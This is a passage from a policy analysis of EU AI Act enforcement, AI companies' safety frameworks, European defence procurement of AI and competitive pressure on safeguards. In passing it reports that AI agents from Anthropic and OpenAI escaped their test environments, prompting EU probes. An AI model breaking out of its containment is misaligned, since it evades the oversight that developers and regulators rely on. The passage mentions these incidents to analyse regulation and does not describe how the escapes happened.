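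The text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little if the Act ignored everything that happened before release. A company could reply that the word covers only the development of models that later reach the market, which would exclude an experimental model that the company never sells. The exemption is also less useful to a company if the escaped agents ran on a model it was already selling.

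The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

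## Has European regulation changed what companies do?

European regulation has clearly affected what AI companies write down and tell regulators, but there is much less evidence that it has made them more careful. Since the Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to show that they meet legal requirements, and Google has widened the list of dangers its framework covers. However, four of the leading developers have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, some before the Code and some after.

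All the independent assessments of these companies use evidence from before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine them. They show how the companies behaved while the duties applied but nobody could yet punish a breach.

### How much of the Code was already normal practice?

A law can look effective because it requires what companies already did. While experts were still drafting the Code, researchers at Oxford University compared its safety measures with documents from more than a dozen developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The researchers were looking for precedents and did not check compliance, and a relevant passage may promise far less than the Code requires. Still, the drafters were mostly asking for things that part of the industry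 had already put in writing. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it wrote that the Code advanced values it had "long" championed.

No developer seems to have published its first safety framework because of the Code. Most existing frameworks follow from promises companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. xAI is the closest to an exception. It replaced a draft with a final framework in August 2025, weeks after agreeing to sign the Code's safety chapter, but it had already promised a framework in Seoul. Mistral made the same promise and later signed the whole Code, but it had not published a framework by June 2026.

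The dates of companies' safety frameworks help show where the Code could have had an effect. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures. OpenAI's version dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, so neither could have been a response to the final Code, although companies had seen earlier drafts. Meta revised its framework four days after the Code came out, the same month it refused to sign. Google and xAI allow the best comparison because both issued new versions after agreeing to follow the safety chapter.

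### Google and xAI before and after

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strong enforcement of the AI Act. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. The criteria resemble parts of the Code but are not the same, so a low score does not mean that a company is breaking European law. The researchers judged only what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do.

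Google and xAI updated their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on several criteria as a result. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but the August version said that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify". It removed the draft's specific capability thresholds a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests.

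Google strengthened some parts of its framework and weakened others. Its September version was the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four areas of risk that the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation. But Google had deleted its list of the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release. It had also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and it could now justify a release by arguing that the model added little to the risk already posed by competitors' models.

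The Code requires signatories to define and assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. After agreeing to that, Google told the public less than before about who makes its safety decisions. It may have told the AI Office more, since signatories give that office their full framework. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can also simplify its public text while improving its internal procedures. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google did this without seeing what it gave the AI Office.

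### The 2026 grades

The most recent independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which wants stricter rules for AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic again came first, with a C+.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. The reference to deadlines suggests that the law encouraged companies to publish more, but it groups American and European deadlines together, so it does not show how much was due to the Code.

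The grades in the table cover the companies' safety practices as a whole. The earlier grades come from the edition announced in December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Grade in 2025 | Grade in 2026 | Public framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | Yes |
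| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | No |

Signing the Code did not predict improvement. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Mistral came last. The law could still have had an effect, because Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. The grades also depend on much more than frameworks. Reviewers marked xAI down partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, which may have lowered some grades. OpenAI's fall was tiny, as its score of 2.28 is almost on the border between C and C+.

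### Where the Code probably made a difference

The clearest evidence that the Code has changed a company's documents concerns harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories must always consider. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says shows how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the Code (OpenAI, 2026). According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the new document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the Code's four risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason OpenAI covers it again.

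The Code may not be the only reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation to their frameworks during 2025, so the industry may already have been moving that way. Naming a risk is also much easier for a company than holding back a model because of it.

There is also some evidence about conduct. In late July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The two American companies did this days before the Commission could fine them for failing to report. The duty to report serious incidents had already existed for a year and probably contributed to these disclosures. But officials described the briefings as voluntary, and the Commission later complained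 that it had learned of other cases from the press.

Many companies did not publish the required summary of their training material. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the companies that the Commission questioned about copyright had still not done so a year after the rule took effect, and that none had joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Writing a summary is much easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities, so these failures suggest that rules achieve little until someone enforces them.

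OpenAI gives the law more credit, saying in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it has strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework". It had good reason to look cooperative when it published this on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start fining companies.

### Does a legal minimum discourage bigger promises?

Regulation might even lead companies to promise less. Developers have a reason to promise only the legal minimum if a regulator can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, as California now can under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but they think frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

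In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 instead of relying on its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic says it will also use the framework for "other regulatory requirements", while the RSP may go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI made the same division five months later. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law, and put the parts relevant to regulators in a Frontier Governance Framework.

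Anthropic's division of its commitments between two documents supports part of the argument. Stelling and colleagues had to choose one to score, and picked the RSP because it was more comprehensive. So the promises that regulators can most easily enforce were the narrower set, and Anthropic kept the rest in the RSP, which it could change more freely. Two months later, it removed the pause pledge from the RSP.

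Fear of fines is not a good explanation for why Anthropic dropped the pledge. Karnofsky had wanted the change since before California passed SB 53, and Anthropic had already reduced the legal risk of keeping the pledge in the RSP by creating a separate legal document. Companies were also making their promises conditional before either SB 53 or the final Code existed. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones.

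Google's rewording in September 2025 better fits the argument that legal risk leads companies to weaken their commitments. Google had just agreed to follow the Code when it changed a promise that it "will" update its safety arguments to say that it "may" do so if it considers that necessary. A regulator would find the new version much harder to enforce. However, Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether legal risk was the reason.

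A separate voluntary policy also protects a company less than it might seem to, because a company that falsely claims to follow its policy could face a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI.

### Does a common minimum make caution cheaper?

The opposing argument is that regulation could allow companies to keep promises that competition would otherwise wear down. A developer that is more careful than its competitors may lose business to them, but not if the law makes all of them take the same precaution. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it published its compliance framework, saying that SB 53 stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensifies. The word "quietly" is accurate, because a company can still abandon a commitment under SB 53 if it publishes its reasons.

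The companies' statements suggest that a common rule would matter to them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute points out that both said they would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Companies risk little by supporting a rule that may never exist, so these statements don't show what they would actually do.

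SaferAI's scores show that a legal minimum could require much more than most companies now promise. A company that copied the best provision from each of the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive in charge of these risks, and seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audits. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, so the law could require both.

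So far the law seems to have had more effect on light duties, such as writing documents and briefing officials, than on demanding ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened their pause pledges, and several reviewers for the Index blamed conditions tied to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. But the argument for a common minimum has hardly had a fair test, because an unenforced rule does not make a company feel safe from careless rivals. Enforcement since August 2026 should provide that test.

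Even with enforcement, the minimum may differ between companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office must apply the law using definitions that it barely controls and cannot easily compare. Each company decides for itself what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when it has tested enough. If one developer sets a strict threshold and another a loose one, both might satisfy the regulator, and the stricter company would still be at a disadvantage for its caution.

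Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them. This would make it easier to compare companies and criticise the laxer ones, but it would not by itself remove their advantage. The AI Office could also bring standards closer together through a taskforce it chairs, in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission. The group could agree on demanding thresholds, though its members would also have a shared interest in easy ones.

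### Calls for delay and American objections

Companies have adapted to the European rules, but they and the US government have also tried to change them. In early July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. It would have covered the duties on general-purpose models, due to start the following month, and the rules for high-risk uses of AI, due a year later. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties on general-purpose models began on time, and Mistral signed the Code.

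American officials objected too. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. The Commission published the Code anyway, about two months later than planned. The letter's influence on the final text is hard to judge, because many companies were lobbying the drafters at the same time.

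The wider dispute over technology rules had become more heated by the time the Commission was preparing to use its new powers in July 2026. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large online platforms, and had nothing to do with AI safety. But the Commission also enforces the AI Act, and most of the largest AI developers are American, so officials have to expect a similar reaction if they fine one of them.

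Researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise the appeal, said the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission has since sent formal questions to developers and, according to Bloomberg, plans proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. American pressure has therefore not stopped enforcement, but it might still influence how large a fine the Commission is willing to impose.

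The AI Office's small staff could also limit enforcement. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Financial Express reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office as a whole.

Companies can also put pressure on regulators by keeping products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple delayed several AI features there, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. The following month Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using people's posts to train AI, an issue governed by data protection law. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, so they are little evidence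 of how burdensome those duties are.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the change, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on a system's purpose rather than the capability of its underlying model. It includes software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Companies that build these systems now have longer to prepare for duties such as running a risk management system.

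| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
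| Safety and transparency duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the short delay for marking AI-generated content did not apply to other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

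Postponing the high-risk rules left the duties on general-purpose models in place. OpenAI, for example, still has all its duties under Articles 53 and 55, whatever its customers build with its models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission began enforcing these duties as planned on 2 August, six days after the Omnibus took effect. The delay may still help the large developers indirectly, because a business that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has less reason to demand safety information from the developer until its own duties start in December 2027.

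The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The office now also supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Freshfields reports that this proposal failed and the final law only simplified the paperwork. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause in European AI regulation.

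It is hard to say how much industry or American pressure contributed to the delay. Companies had asked for one a year before it came, but there was also a practical reason to postpone. According to the law firm CMS, the technical standards and official guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet detailed duties without standards explaining how.

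In their 2025 letter, the companies asked the EU to delay both the duties on general-purpose models and a second set of rules. The EU was ready to enforce the duties, since the Code was available and the AI Office already existed, and it kept them on schedule. It delayed only the rules it was not ready to enforce, so lobbying alone does not seem to explain the delay.

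## Could a European government press a company as the Pentagon did?

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A European defence ministry could ask a supplier to accept "all lawful uses" without breaking the Act, and could stop buying from one that refused. Punishing the supplier further would be harder, though procurement law permits more than some commentators suggest.

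### What the Act leaves to member states

Under Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private organisations as well as public ones, so a ministry's targeting software stays outside the Act even if the ministry hires a company to run it.

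The reasons appear in the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the legislators thought international law a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also explains what happens when a system has both military and civilian uses:

- If a company sells a system only for military use, the Act does not apply.
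- If an army uses a system sold for civilian purposes, the army's use is exempt.
- If a company sells one system for both purposes, it must comply with the Act, but the army's use is still exempt.
- If a police force takes over a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must make sure the system complies.

Article 2(3) mentions only AI "systems", while the safety duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army therefore has to test it and reduce its systemic risks, but the Act does not require the developer to restrict what the army does with it. A model built for one army and never offered to anyone else is a harder case, though the protection for national security powers probably keeps it outside the Act.

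The boundary between national security and ordinary policing is also uncertain. An agency might use the same software to search for foreign spies and for burglars, and the AI Act would cover only the second use. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis that also appeared on Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's national security exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a court might narrow it. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law simply by citing national security when it makes telecoms companies hand over data.

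The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s AI Blind Spot* (2026) calls for the EU to review the military exemption and to track systems that move from military to civilian use. The treaty limits how far the EU could go, but the EU can attach conditions to its funding. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, will not support lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of target. This restriction is close to one of the two limits the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop.

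### Would a company have anyone to appeal to?

TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) claims that "Europe cannot have this argument at all", because a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, adds that such a company would have no designation to challenge or regulator to appeal to.

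The AI Act would not help a company if a European government pressed it as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic. But Anthropic had no AI regulator to appeal to either. It sued under procurement law and the US Constitution, and Europe has counterparts to both.

National ministries buy most of Europe's military equipment, and Directive 2009/81/EC sets common rules for their larger defence contracts. Under Article 39, a ministry may exclude a bidder if it finds, including from secret intelligence, that the bidder is not reliable enough to rule out risks to the state's security. According to the directive's preamble, such risks can come from features of the product, so a ministry could argue that a model trained to refuse military tasks poses one. That argument would resemble the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Claude.

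A company excluded in this way loses only that contract, though other ministries might copy the decision. The ministry must give rejected bidders its reasons if they ask, and must normally wait at least ten days after announcing the winner before signing the contract. During that time, a rejected company can ask an independent review body to suspend or overturn the decision. Anthropic got no such pause before the Pentagon excluded it. However, an American company might have less protection than a European one, because member states can decide whether to let suppliers from outside the EU bid.

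Governments can also avoid the directive by invoking Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them set aside the usual rules to protect essential security interests, particularly in the arms trade. They have not embraced the directive. A paper from the French think tank IRIS (2026) describes the reform of defence procurement as a problem of acceptability and discusses how to get states to embrace new rules "this time".

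France moved towards using such exceptions for AI in June 2026. In the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. She said this would allow exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law and cut some delays from months to weeks. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force", which would exclude an office chatbot. Vautrin's list of benefits was broader and included intelligence and cybersecurity.

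The declaration is meant to speed up purchases and bring in start-ups, and nothing suggests that France intends to use it against a company that refuses a military use. The declaration could still weaken such a company's position, because when a ministry buys without a competition, there are no losing bidders with rights to defend. If someone challenged the purchase, the ministry would have to justify its exception to the competition requirement, because the Court of Justice interprets these exceptions narrowly.

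A company punished for public criticism could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' freedom of expression. A government may restrict that freedom for national security, but only if the restriction is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society. The company would have to show that the ministry was reacting to its speech and not to its refusal, a question on which the American courts disagreed. A post like Hegseth's would make the ministry's motive much easier to prove.

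A dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could therefore happen in Europe, but a government there would find it harder to do everything the Pentagon did. It could lawfully refuse to buy from the company and might exclude it from sensitive work. It would need a legal basis, as the Pentagon did, to order every military contractor to end unrelated business with the company, and procurement law does not provide one.

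### What a defence ministry could still demand

A ministry can set contract terms before companies bid. France's defence procurement agency is already rewriting its clauses to require open systems that can incorporate AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own AI agency, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). It could add an "all lawful uses" clause in the same way.

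After signing a public contract, the French state can end it in the public interest, or change its terms on its own authority if it preserves the contract's overall balance and protects the supplier financially. If the country faces a serious threat, the government can also requisition goods and services by decree, roughly as the Defense Production Act allows in the United States. The French government is not known to have used any of these powers to remove an AI company's usage restriction.

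An "all lawful uses" clause might permit less in Europe than in the United States, at least for surveillance, because European law is stricter. In *Privacy International*, the Court of Justice ruled out laws that make telecoms companies send everyone's communications data to the security services. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires safeguards when governments intercept communications in bulk. These rules would not prevent some of the uses that worried Amodei, such as analysing data bought from brokers.

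The law is less reassuring on autonomous weapons. France's defence ministry has said it will not use lethal weapons that are entirely outside human control, but this is the ministry's own policy, which it could change just as the Pentagon could change its directive.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

Mistral's dealings with the French armed forces ministry are the best available evidence of how a European ministry treats an AI supplier. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, said in January 2025 that he wanted to use Mistral's products. That March the company signed a first agreement with AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, according to the ministry. A framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that it lasts three years.

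The French defence ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI covers all the armed forces and several public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. AMIAD manages the agreement, and Mistral adapts its models using military data. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) lists uses such as drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon, some of which are close to combat. The partners are also researching robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

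The agreement's usage terms are not known to be public, but Mistral's standard terms are. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare". OpenAI deleted almost the same wording in January 2024. However, Mistral's policy does not apply to its open-source models or to products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure.

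An officer would break the policy by using Mistral's public chatbot to plan an attack, but not by using the same model on the army's servers. Mistral says it will deploy its products for the ministry on French infrastructure. The ban does not apply if the ministry or a partner runs that infrastructure. If Mistral runs it, the ban would apply under the standard terms unless the two sides agreed otherwise, which they almost certainly would for a military contract.

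The exemption was still in the policy in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that a June update changed three sentences, none about military use.

Mistral's standard terms for customers who run its products themselves, last revised in March 2026, allow it one audit a year with ten business days' notice. It can also demand access to the customer's premises and computers, and order the destruction of unauthorised copies (Mistral AI, 2026). On paper, these rights go further than those Anthropic had with the Pentagon. But the terms apply the usage policy only to audio products, so an auditor would have no general ban on military use to enforce. A defence ministry may also have negotiated the audits away.

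Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, defends this approach on principle. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in May, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to make such decisions, and that the company's responsibility is to choose its customers. He also promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation".

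Choosing customers carefully is a real limit, but it is weak after the sale because a trusted government can change its policies or lose an election. Mensch's position is also convenient for his company, which earns 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue from defence and has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

No known evidence shows that France demanded the exemption for customers' own infrastructure. The policy containing it took effect 18 days before the framework agreement, but Mistral had been working with AMIAD since March, so the order of events proves little. The exemption also covers banks and manufacturers that run Mistral's models themselves, which suggests an ordinary commercial reason. Mistral was already willing to let the military make its own decisions, so France had no need to press it.

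The ministry would also have some bargaining power if Mistral changed its mind. The ministry already runs an internal AI platform, GenIAl, on its own network with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot switch off a copy the ministry already has. LeMagIT reports that GenIAl passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025.

### European forces that depend on American models

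Washington may have influenced the terms on which European governments buy American AI. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University warns that the designation of Anthropic could create legal and financial problems for NATO allies whose shared systems include Claude. She also points out that neither Anthropic's limits nor OpenAI's ban the mass surveillance of foreigners, so they don't protect Europeans from such surveillance by American agencies.

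European governments were nearly silent about the dispute, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, partly because they did not want to weaken the alliance further. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "a hammer blow to the trustworthiness of US technology". That loss of trust gives European ministries a reason to buy from companies such as Mistral, which impose fewer limits on military customers than Anthropic did.

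### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot fine a company or block a model. Britain has also used persuasion. It co-hosted the Seoul summit, which led some companies to write safety frameworks, although the leading companies had already written their own.

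The American dispute could also affect British defence because, according to Rosen, Anthropic's models reach the Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir. If the Pentagon made Palantir remove Claude from shared products, the ministry could lose access without having made any decision about Anthropic. No usage terms for Claude in British defence are known to be public.

The ministry could also pressure a supplier directly. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister can put a company that threatens national security on a debarment list, which can shut it out of public contracts. The minister must first notify the company, which then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. It can also appeal, but only by arguing that the minister made a material mistake of law. As in the EU, the government can cite national security to exempt a contract from the usual rules.

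### The three approaches compared

The British column combines safety testing with defence procurement, because the United Kingdom has no single law that covers both.

| | US defence pressure | EU regulation | UK approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment affected | Usage restrictions on military customers | Development commitments, such as testing and incident reporting | Testing before release; usage terms in defence contracts |
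| Instrument | "All lawful uses" clause, backed by supply chain risk designation | AI Act, with the voluntary Code of Practice | Voluntary testing agreements; Procurement Act 2023 |
| Sanction | Loss of contracts and exclusion from defence work | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | None for refusing tests; possible debarment for a threat to national security |
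| Procedure before the sanction | Written finding; in urgent cases the company may be heard afterwards | Commission must hear the company before fining it | Notice and eight working days before debarment |
| Right of appeal | Federal courts; the D.C. Circuit for § 4713 exclusions | EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | Courts can overturn a debarment for a material mistake of law |

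## Is competition a better explanation than government pressure?

Competition explains the changes that no official is known to have requested better than government pressure does. The clearest example is a clause in OpenAI's main safety policy of April 2025, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful. But competition is a poor explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, when both still had close rivals. OpenAI did so mainly because its models had broken out of their test environments.

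### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's capacity to improve itself. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. But if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it must then meet three conditions:

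- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, states the central point more briefly: "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause relaxes a commitment under this reference's definition because it makes a duty conditional.

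OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If that rival had almost none, OpenAI could keep only slightly more. The first condition also becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is on the market, since a second one adds less risk.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, which still appears to be in force. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of the framework, but no replacement appears among the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November.

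Other companies' policies contain similar conditions. Google's framework of September 2025 lets it defend a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely make a catastrophe possible, so a model that only matched a rival's would not qualify. xAI fits this pattern less well, because the promises it weakened in August 2025 did not depend on what rivals did.

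No government is known to have asked for any of these conditions, and several companies adopted them within about a year, which suggests a cause common to the industry. Competition is the obvious candidate, but the companies also copy one another. In its framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and says its new reports parallel Anthropic's.

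### Two companies and one safeguard

A company can drop a safeguard it wants because of what it expects a rival to do. Safeguards can be expensive. For instance, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 per cent in computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Suppose two AI companies each earn 4 units and a safeguard costs 1. If only one company drops the safeguard, its product becomes cheaper and it takes sales worth 1 from the other. Each company also values an industry free of catastrophic accidents at 5, but gets this benefit only if both keep the safeguard, because one careless developer can cause an accident. The table shows what each choice is worth to one of the companies.

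| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps it** | 4 − 1 + 5 = 8 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| **Company drops it** | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 |

If the company is sure that its rival will keep the safeguard, it prefers to keep it too, because keeping it yields 8 and dropping it yields 5. If it is sure that its rival will drop the safeguard, it prefers to drop it too, because dropping it yields 4 and keeping it yields 2. Two companies that both want a safe industry can therefore both drop the safeguard if each expects the other to do so.

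Usually a company can only guess whether its rival will keep the safeguard. If *p* is the probability that the rival will, keeping the safeguard is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and dropping it is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so keeping it is better when *p* is above 0.4. The chance that every rival keeps the safeguard falls as the number of rivals grows. With five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to keep it, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent.

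Competition gives companies a reason to care about one another's safety practices. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain of making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Outside evaluators could help by showing each company what the others are doing.

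### How a government changes the outcome

A government can impose the same rule on both companies. A fine of 3 for dropping the safeguard would reduce the bottom row of the table to 2 and 1, so each company would do better to keep the safeguard whatever its rival did. The EU's fines could work this way if companies expect officials to impose them.

A government can also reward companies for dropping the safeguard. Suppose it offers a contract worth 4 to any supplier without the safeguard, and splits the contract if both companies qualify. A company now gets 9 if it alone drops the safeguard, and each gets 6 if both do. Both companies drop it and end up worse off than if both had kept it.

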